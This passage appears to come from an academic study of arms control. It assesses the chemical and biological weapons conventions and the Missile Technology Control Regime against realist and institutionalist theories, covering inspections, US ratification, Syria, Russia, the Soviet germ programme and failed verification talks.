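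Members must also declare civilian plants that handle listed chemicals or make large quantities of certain other organic chemicals, and must open them to routine inspection. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative, with inspectors checking that a declaration is accurate. Plant managers can protect trade secrets under agreed rules. In 2025 inspectors visited 200 sites in 39 countries: 11 for Schedule 1 chemicals, 49 for Schedule 2, 10 for Schedule 3 and 130 plants making other chemicals. The OPCW plans 210 such visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though its head warned in March 2026 that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the British government described a return to 241 as "restoring" the programme.

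The OPCW costs little to run compared with defence budgets. Its members set spending for 2026 at about €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025).

By June 2014 inspectors had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. If there are still about 5,000, 200 visits a year give the average site a 4 per cent chance of being inspected. By the same arithmetic as before, that would deter a cheater only if the loss from being caught were at least 24 times the gain from cheating. The average is misleading because Schedule 1 and 2 sites get far more attention, and because a weapons programme would have to escape the notice of both inspectors and foreign intelligence services for years. But a government that wanted to cheat would be very unlikely to do so at a declared site.

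Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. Under the treaty's text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the team must arrive "in the minimum time possible". The inspected state may propose a different perimeter and argue about it, but it must let the team inside the perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country. It can still cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and limit access to certain rooms, provided that it tries to show its compliance in some other way.

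No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the treaty's early years but never asked for one. In 2020, when Syrian violations were well documented, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as uncharted territory. A government that asks may have to reveal how it knows where to look. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspect has used the 108 hours to clean up, the accused state can claim innocence. It can also demand an inspection in return. The possibility of a challenge may deter some cheating, but nobody can observe that, and a threat unused for 29 years must have lost some of its force.

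### The American ratification fight

The treaty nearly failed in the United States. Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate leadership scheduled a vote for September 1996, but the administration asked for a postponement after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. The following spring Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition.

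Opponents argued that the treaty would constrain only honest countries. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had not signed. Russia had signed but not ratified, and a Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed that Soviet laboratories had developed a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks. James Woolsey, as director of the CIA, had told senators in 1994 that he did not have high confidence that the United States could detect violations, especially small ones. Supporters did not claim that verification would be perfect, but answered that in 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of the existing American stockpile. The country would give up those weapons anyway, they argued, and might as well oblige others to do the same. Some added that violations too small to detect would also be too small to change the outcome of a war.

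In the Senate debate, critics also expected inspectors from China or Iran to steal American companies' formulas, and they doubted that the Constitution allowed foreigners to search private plants without a warrant. But the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body of the companies with most at stake, lobbied for ratification. It had advised the negotiators on how to inspect a plant without exposing its trade secrets. It also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, because members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after entry into force. The association estimated that American firms could lose as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. Staying out would also have left the country without American inspectors or a seat on the Council.

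The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force. Every Democrat and 29 Republicans voted for it, seven more than the required two-thirds. Dole had changed his mind the day before. China ratified the day after the vote, and Pakistan, Iran and Russia followed by the end of the year.

The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the treaty. One forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, and another requires a search warrant if an owner refuses entry. Senators struck out five more, including one that would have delayed ratification until Russia ratified. The 1998 law implementing the treaty went further, allowing the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty gives members no such right. The United States thus agreed to inspections anywhere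 in the world but kept a legal means of refusing them at home, as an offensive realist would expect of a great power.

The chemical companies' role fits none of the three theories well, because a trade ban that made staying out of the treaty costly for exporters helped win the vote. The treaty would probably have failed if the industry had opposed it, whatever the balance of power.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States prepared air strikes, but then agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined on 14 September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them abroad for destruction in 2014, and inspectors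 later confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production plants.

But Syria's declaration was false. Its forces had kept some sarin, and in April 2017 they used it to kill more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. After 2014 they also dropped cylinders of chlorine on rebel areas, which *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* describes as an option for any regime that has lost its sarin and mustard gas. OPCW staff found inconsistencies in Syria's account and reported 26 unresolved issues from 2014 onwards. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records that only seven of them had been settled by May 2026.

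Identifying the culprits was harder, because it required political agreement. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate in the Security Council. Russia has no veto in the OPCW, whose members voted by 82 to 24 in June 2018 to give the organisation its own team to identify who was behind attacks in Syria. In April 2020 the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out.

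In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the facilities behind the attacks, and to resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended Syria's vote and several other rights, the first time it had done this to any member. The only military response had come from outside the treaty, when the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in April 2017 and, with Britain and France, at other targets a year later.

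Inspectors had made the chance of detection, *p* in the cheater's calculation, fairly high. Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, could live with detection because the loss that followed, *L*, was small. His government was fighting for its survival, Russia shielded it in the Security Council, and a vote in The Hague was worth little to him, so better inspectors would not have deterred him. The full extent of the programme began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024.

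The new government let the inspectors in. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, flew to Damascus in February 2025. No director-general had visited Syria before. He brought a member of the team that identifies perpetrators, which had been unable to enter Syria since its creation in 2018. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now suspected that there were more than 100 others. By March 2026 its staff had collected tens of thousands of pages of documents.

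Even with a willing government, the work has gone badly at times. In August 2025 experts from the old programme told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The organisation thought they might count as chemical weapons and asked the authorities to leave them in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, Syrian officials told them the cylinders had disappeared. The next day the officials said someone had removed them in December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard the inspectors saw parts that might have come from the cylinders.

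In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of hidden munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at undeclared sites. The government destroyed 42 of the bombs, and the OPCW verified this in August. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's head, called it the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency's report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

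The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete the measures demanded in 2020 first, and the OPCW reported in May that it had completed none. The Conference had relaxed this condition in November 2025 by letting the Council decide in the light of "any progress made". Washington had announced a day earlier that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, Naharnet, 2026). The new government had earned some goodwill by its conduct, but it also had better foreign support than the old one.

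### Russia

Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017, with inspectors watching. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed this. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess died in July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. In August 2020 another Novichok nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the leading opponent of Vladimir Putin.

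The members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, with Russia's agreement. No member asked for a challenge inspection in Russia. Britain and its allies expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, which any state could have done without a treaty.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin that occurs in a South American frog, in samples from his body. Arias replied that the use of any toxic chemical to kill counts as use of a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, which made the legal question easy to settle but did not show who had killed Navalny.

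Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using chemicals in their war. After three OPCW visits to Ukraine, laboratory tests found CS, a tear gas, in grenades and soil from the front line. The convention allows police to use CS but bans it as a method of warfare. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemicals, and the OPCW did not say who had used them. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies such accusations. In July 2025 it asked for a technical visit of its own, which was still under discussion in spring 2026.

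Two gaps in the treaty make this case harder than Syria's. Members must declare their stocks of riot control agents but, as the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) explains, they need not accept regular inspections of them. The secretariat also has no standing power to name perpetrators outside Syria. Members would have to grant that power case by case, and they have not done so for Ukraine.

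However, in November 2023 they voted Russia off the Executive Council, where it had sat since 1997, and it has failed to regain its seat every year since. Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, which cites Ukraine's foreign ministry, reports that Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46 in November 2026. The Russian ambassador to the OPCW complained that countries with common military and political interests would hold more than a third of the seats, according to the state news agency Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026). China has a similar complaint. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Daxue, a senior Chinese diplomat, as saying that members increasingly resort to votes, which threatens the tradition of consensus.

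Russia remains a member and still votes in the Conference. Losing its seat on the Executive Council is embarrassing, and Russia evidently cares enough to keep standing for election, but reports of chemical weapons use at the front have continued.

### A useless weapon or a useful institution?

A realist can explain much of this by the weapon's limited military value. Gas drifts with the wind, and troops with masks and suits can survive it, though the suits slow them down. Nuclear weapons are a better deterrent, and a modern air force has better ways to attack. By 1990 chemical weapons mattered most to countries that had neither, some of which regarded them as a cheap substitute for a nuclear bomb. The great powers thus hardly needed the weapons they gave up, though the weaker states they asked to do the same might have. On this view the gain from cheating, *G*, was small for the powers that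 wrote the treaty, so their cooperation shows little about how they would behave over a weapon that could decide a war.

The pattern of membership supports this reading. Egypt and Israel, which have fought each other in four major wars, are both outside the convention, and so is North Korea. Syria stayed out as long as it saw its chemical arsenal as a counterweight to Israel's presumed nuclear one. This pattern would be expected from Jervis's claim that cooperation is easier where states gain little by exploiting one another.

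But if the weapons were useless, the great powers could have scrapped them without inspectors. The United States had not given up chemical weapons before the negotiations. The 1985 law covered the old stockpile, and the army began making a new generation of nerve-gas shells in 1987. The prospect of a treaty helped end that programme. A realist might reply that the powers wanted inspectors in other countries and accepted them at home in return. That is plausible, but it means that reciprocity under common rules got them something they could not get alone.

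India is the best evidence that the convention itself had an effect. In 1992 India and Pakistan, which had fought three wars, signed a joint declaration renouncing chemical weapons, but nobody checked compliance and India kept its stockpile. In 1997, when the convention required a declaration, India disclosed about 1,000 tonnes, and by 2009 it had destroyed all of it under inspection. India may have given up little, since by 1997 it could rely on a nuclear option, but it disclosed and destroyed the weapons only when the treaty required it.

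Glaser's test requires a guess at what would have happened without the treaty. The United States would probably have destroyed its old stocks anyway. Russia, short of money in the 1990s, would have received much less foreign help destroying its stocks, since donors wanted proof of destruction. Syria would have surrendered part of its arsenal under American threats, but somebody would have had only a few weeks to devise a procedure for counting and removing it. Later, OPCW staff recorded the gaps in Syria's account for ten years, which helped them question the new government when it took over.

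### Scoring the six questions

| Question | What happened | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Who joins?** | Nearly every state, including all the great powers; a few states in dangerous regions stay out. | Institutionalism, with defensive realism close behind |
| **What does it restrict?** | All chemical weapons, with the greatest burden on the two largest possessors. | Institutionalism |
| **How much inspection?** | Regular visits to destruction sites and industry; no challenge inspection in 29 years. | Institutionalism for routine visits, offensive realism for challenges |
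| **What exemptions?** | Small, written ones open to all, such as riot control for police; a broad one in American law. | Institutionalism for the treaty, offensive realism for American practice |
| **What follows a violation?** | Syria lost its vote after four years; Russia lost a Council seat. | Mostly offensive realism |
| **Does it survive a shift in power?** | Yes. No member has withdrawn, despite China's rise and the breakdown between Russia and the West. | Institutionalism or defensive realism |

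The convention's score on restrictions counts against the prediction, inferred from realism, that the strongest states would write rules mainly for the weak. The formal limits were the same for every member, and the United States and Russia had far more chemical weapons to destroy than anyone else. The result only partly supports institutionalism, because members left riot control agents, which an army could use on a battlefield, almost unchecked.

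Defensive realism has a stronger case on the last question than the table may suggest. If an attacker gains little from chemical weapons, that can explain why a state stays in the treaty while its rivals grow stronger, without any credit to the OPCW. The treaty has never faced the harder test of a new chemical weapon that could win a war between great powers.

The conclusion about violations rests on two cases, but they are the most serious in the treaty's history. Institutionalists can point out that the OPCW established many of the facts and that members imposed penalties over Russian objections. Still, a great power suffered less than a weak one. Members created a team to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria but have created none for Ukraine, where the suspect is a nuclear power.

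## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, making, storing or acquiring germs or toxins as weapons. The ban is a generation older than the one on chemical weapons and just as complete, but no organisation checks whether members obey it. The Soviet Union, which helped to write the treaty, approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme a few months before signing and ran the programme in secret for two decades.

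### The American renunciation

The American programme began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s the army had a factory and a stockpile, and trials in the Pacific had suggested that germ weapons could work over large areas. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the programme ended just when 25 years of effort had succeeded. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate, and limit itself to defensive research. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years.

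The reasoning was mostly military. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they cannot stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight largely determine how many people they infect, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled the president saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, worried that if the United States kept proving that germ weapons worked, poorer states would learn to make a weapon of mass destruction they could afford.

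So *G*, the gain from cheating, looked small for a country with nuclear weapons and potentially large for one without. The United States would give up little under a ban, which would help to preserve its lead, as an offensive realist would expect. But Nixon acted before there was a treaty and asked for nothing in return. Glaser's case for restraint as a form of self-help explains that decision better.

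### The terms of the treaty

Diplomats had always discussed biological weapons together with chemical ones until Britain, which had abandoned its own germ weapons, proposed a separate treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

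Members may keep germs and toxins for medicine, defence and other peaceful work, in amounts that such work justifies. Whether a flask of anthrax is legal therefore depends on what it is for. When the treaty entered into force in March 1975, members had nine months to destroy any weapons they held, but they did not have to declare the weapons or prove that they had destroyed them.

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council. Members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto one. No member complained to the Council for half a century, until Russia accused the United States in October 2022 of military biological work in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for an investigation, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten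 members abstained.

Governments have been willing to join on these terms. The convention has 189 members, only four fewer than the chemical treaty (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928, and by the late 1960s the work was going badly. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics. Igor Domaradskij, who worked in the programme as a scientist, claimed that the military command considered closing the programme. Moscow may have come close to Nixon's decision, for some of the same reasons.

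Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the reversal largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money for the new science of genetic engineering. He reportedly said the party's leaders would not pay for medicine, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov was the decisive influence. His ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and needed a reason to keep it. The party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971.

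The new programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of the sites, and others belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian drug industry. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents for use in weapons. Its scientists worked on smallpox, plague and Marburg virus, and tried to engineer strains resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. Its stocks in 1990 still consisted of natural strains.

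Medium-range bombers carrying spray tanks and bomblets could not reach the continental United States except Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the weapons were meant for Europe and China. Several of the scientists also named China as the target, because its population was so much larger than the Soviet Union's.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Spores had escaped from a biological weapons plant, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. When the United States asked for consultations in March 1980, they gave the same explanation, which some Western scientists, including Meselson, found plausible. Meselson could not work in the city until 1992. Using little more than interviews, gravestones and a list of the victims' families, his team showed that nearly all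 the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day. A team with a right to visit in 1979 could probably have established this in weeks.

The programme came to light through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, and in March 1990 the American and British governments protested in private. They raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew of it. He was lying about biological weapons in the same period that he accepted inspection of chemical weapons, under the accord of June 1990.

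Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to close it but left the officers who ran it in their posts. After further defections, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into promising access to its biological sites in a joint statement in September 1992. American and British teams visited civilian institutes, and Russian teams went to American and British sites in return, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. Talks on access to Russia's military laboratories dragged on from 1993 until they stopped in 1996.

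American and European funding to convert the Biopreparat and agricultural sites to civilian work achieved more than the agreement did, because it gave foreigners regular access to the sites. Three military laboratories remained closed to foreigners, and Russia under Vladimir Putin has gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. In 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those that future armies would have.

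### What Moscow believed about Washington

The Soviet programme is the strongest evidence in this case for realism, especially offensive realism. The Soviet Union signed a treaty that nobody could enforce, and broke it while the United States, its main rival, was disarming. But how the violation bears on each theory depends on whether Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. The documents on the 1971 decision that would answer this remain secret, so historians have had to rely on interviews and inference.

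Some evidence suggests that Soviet suspicion was real. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies.

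The Americans had themselves encouraged such suspicion. The FBI and the army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent passed on the claim that a secret offensive programme continued. Nixon's national security staff learned of this only in early 1971 and ended it by mid-year. In a joint history published in 2012, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing belief, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported from the same book that the operation may also have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that interviews with former Soviet officials had convinced him that the deception did not affect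 the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgements can be right if the deception led the Soviets to expand their anthrax work after they had already decided to cheat.

Other evidence suggests that the top of the government knew better. Zilinskas infers that the heads of the intelligence services, who saw the raw reports, must have known that the Americans had stopped, and that they did not necessarily tell the people below them. He also quotes the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev assuring the Politburo in 1971 that the coming détente with the West was temporary and the country could return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. The programme's secrecy also suggests that it was not meant to deter an attack, since a weapon the enemy does not know about is useful only for surprise or for retaliation after deterrence has failed.

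If Soviet leaders sincerely feared an American programme, the case illustrates the security dilemma, and an institutionalist could argue that good inspections would have reassured them. But inspections might not have worked, because Moscow suspected hidden projects in universities and companies, which no inspector could easily rule out. If the leaders knew that the United States had stopped, they exploited its restraint, as an offensive realist would predict.

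Yet offensive realism cannot explain why the programme nearly closed a few years earlier. Anarchy and Soviet fear of the United States were much the same in 1968 as in 1971. By 1971, however, the science had changed, and a chemist and a general had found a way to win support for the programme. Officials who wanted the programme also supplied much of the information about the American threat, so it may be misleading to speak of what "Moscow" believed. None of the three theories would predict this. Cheating carried little risk without enforcement, and pressure from a domestic lobby made it attractive.

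### Three attempts at verification

In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added defence programmes, vaccine plants and past work on weapons. Nobody checks the declarations, and a member that sends none faces no penalty. In most years since then, fewer than half of the members have filed one, and the share reached about half only around 2021. The Soviet Union filed declarations while it was running its weapons programme, so an unchecked declaration is weak evidence that a member is complying.

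In 1991 members also asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether anyone could verify the ban. The experts reported in 1993 that no single technique would be enough but several together would help. From 1995 a larger body, the Ad Hoc Group, negotiated a protocol with declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspect sites on request. By the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed passages to a 218-page compromise.

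On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not accept the compromise and that no amendment could save it. His first reason, set out in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that too many places could make germ weapons. Chemical weapons plants need special equipment and are few enough to list and visit, but almost any sizeable laboratory could make biological weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Members would declare an almost random sample of these, and inspectors would visit a random sample of the declared sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.

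Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 100 of them and receives ten visits a year. The average site has a one in a thousand chance of a visit, so by the earlier arithmetic the visits deter a violation only if the loss from exposure is 999 times the gain from cheating. The same calculation gave a ratio of 24 for the declared chemical industry.

Mahley also objected that visits could harm innocent countries. The United States had the largest defence programme against germ weapons of any participant. He argued that full declarations about it would show an enemy what the programme could not stop, while exemptions would help a cheater hide violations. Inspectors might also learn a drug company's capacity and methods by walking through its plant. If the company hid things from view, as the rules allowed, it might look guilty. Mahley added that the Senate was unlikely to ratify the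 text and that some delegations wanted to abolish the export controls that supplier countries maintained outside the treaty.

The fear for defence secrets was genuine, but some of those secrets would have looked bad. Six weeks later American newspapers revealed that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do so, and that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet. Neither project used live weapons agents, but inspectors from a hostile country would have been unlikely to trust that the work was defensive. When a defence programme copies an enemy's weapons to study them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish it from an offensive one, and Jervis's theory predicts that cooperation will be difficult under those conditions.

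Iraq's experience suggests that Mahley was wrong in his boldest claim, that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful information. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, United Nations inspectors with very wide powers found that it had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Confronted with the figures, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. A month later, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had put them into bombs and missiles. But the inspectors needed four years and powers that no undefeated state would grant.

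*The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. James Leonard, a former American ambassador to the disarmament talks, had told a congressional panel two weeks before Mahley's speech that even a flawed protocol would make the country safer. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger) reported that the talks collapsed within weeks. They might have failed anyway because of the dispute over export controls, but the American rejection made failure certain. Unlike the chemical manufacturers, the American drug industry had not wanted routine visits, so the administration faced no powerful domestic supporter of the protocol.

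### The working group and the AI proposal

For the next 21 years members met regularly without negotiating on verification. In December 2022 a review conference created a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group must report to the next review conference in 2027, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

The group failed to finish in December 2025, when Russia also blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting. A week of talks in February 2026 brought modest progress. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the British analyst Richard Guthrie, covers the August session. On the first morning, delegates reopened passages they had already accepted in private. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. India wanted any arrangement to treat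 all members equally. Importing countries wanted a way to challenge refused exports, but exporting countries would not agree to one.

By the end of that session delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but members may withdraw their consent to any passage until they have accepted the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal in December the process "risks imploding". If adopted, the draft would create a scientific advisory body, a mechanism for technical cooperation and another working group to discuss what verification might involve, but it would not provide for inspectors.

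The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in a video message that the treaty had helped to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years but still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This seemed to reverse the US policy of 2001. Analysts such as Fluegel (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggested how AI might help, but the White House published no plan.

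The only substantial explanation came on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event alongside the members' meeting in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments complete their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by someone who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, reports that the speakers sidestepped a question about how anyone would test such a system.

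The proposal seems to have had little effect on the negotiations in 2026. At the open meetings in August that CBW Events describes, the chairman said AI was creating new dangers and opportunities in biology, and the American delegation argued about legal force, donors and the selection of experts. Nobody is recorded as presenting a plan for AI verification. Outside the talks, some people have called for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismissed that idea as "disconnected from reality".

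AI could still answer one of Mahley's objections. Software that compared scientific papers, equipment purchases and shipping records might tell inspectors which of 10,000 sites to visit. But its conclusions would depend on the data that governments supplied, and about half of them do not file the yearly form. Biopreparat hid behind a real drug industry whose purchases would have looked much like its own. Inspectors would still have to enter the suspect building, and neither Russia nor the United States has agreed to that.

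### The six questions again

| Question | What happened | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Who joins?** | Nearly every state, including all the great powers. | Any of the three, since joining cost little |
| **What does it restrict?** | All biological weapons, on equal terms for all members, though outsiders can hardly recognise them. | None fits well |
| **How much inspection?** | None; the United States rejected it in 2001 and Russia kept its military laboratories closed. | Offensive realism |
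| **What exemptions?** | Research and defence work, with no agreed limit that anyone checks. | Offensive realism |
| **What follows a violation?** | Private protests, then aid; no penalty under the treaty. | Offensive realism for the violator's escape, defensive realism for the victims' calm |
| **Does it survive a shift in power?** | Yes. It outlasted the Soviet Union, and no great power has left. | Defensive realism or institutionalism |

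The treaty's scope is hard to explain under all three theories. Neither institutionalists nor defensive realists would expect states to ban something that outsiders can neither check nor easily recognise. An offensive realist can say that the text mattered little because the United States had already given up the weapons and the Soviet Union did not intend to. That is probably true of the two superpowers, but the explanation requires treating the many other members as irrelevant.

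The American response to the Soviet violation fits defensive realism better than offensive realism. When the United States learned of the largest germ weapons programme in history, it did not restart its own. It relied on nuclear deterrence, worked on vaccines and paid to convert Soviet laboratories. In the terms of Glaser's inequality, the rival was certain to cheat and the chance of detection was low, but *H*, the harm from undetected cheating, seemed tolerable because the United States could retaliate by other means.

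### Failure and effect

The treaty failed to prevent or detect its worst violation. South Africa, a member since 1975, also ran a small weapons programme in the 1980s, and Iraq had signed but not ratified the treaty when it began its own. None of these states was penalised under the treaty.

The treaty may still have had some effect. CBW Events argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The first claim is sound, but the second is hard to prove, because the nuclear powers had better weapons and many other governments may have found germs too unreliable. American and British restraint is also poor evidence of the treaty's effect, since both countries had given up their biological weapons before the treaty existed.

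The Soviet case is better evidence that the ban had an effect. Because the programme was illegal, Moscow classified it more highly than its nuclear programme and hid it even from most of its own generals. This secrecy removed whatever deterrence the weapons might have provided and made them harder to include in war plans. After Pasechnik revealed the programme, the American and British governments could demand that Moscow close it. Without the ban, the programme would have been as lawful as the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and Yeltsin would have had no breach of law to admit.

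The ban also restricted the United States in small ways after 1972. For example, government lawyers argued over whether the CIA's copy of a Soviet bomblet was legal, a question that would not have come up in 1968.

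## The Missile Technology Control Regime: restriction by suppliers

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a supplier regime, an arrangement in which states that possess a technology agree to restrict its export to others. Its members keep their own missiles, whereas states that join the chemical or biological convention give up the weapon themselves. Seven rich allies founded the MTCR in 1987: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan. It has no treaty, inspectors or permanent staff.

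### How the regime works

According to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry by the late 1970s, and many of these projects coincided with attempts to get nuclear weapons. European companies sold much of the technology. The Reagan administration made missile controls official policy in 1982 and opened talks with its allies the next year. The United States and six allies negotiated in secret and announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

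The strictest rules cover missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) explains that the founders considered 500 kg the minimum weight of a first-generation nuclear warhead and 300 km the minimum range for a strategic strike. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) traces the range to the Soviet Scud missile. The negotiators had already given up on stopping the spread of the Scud, which about a dozen countries had.

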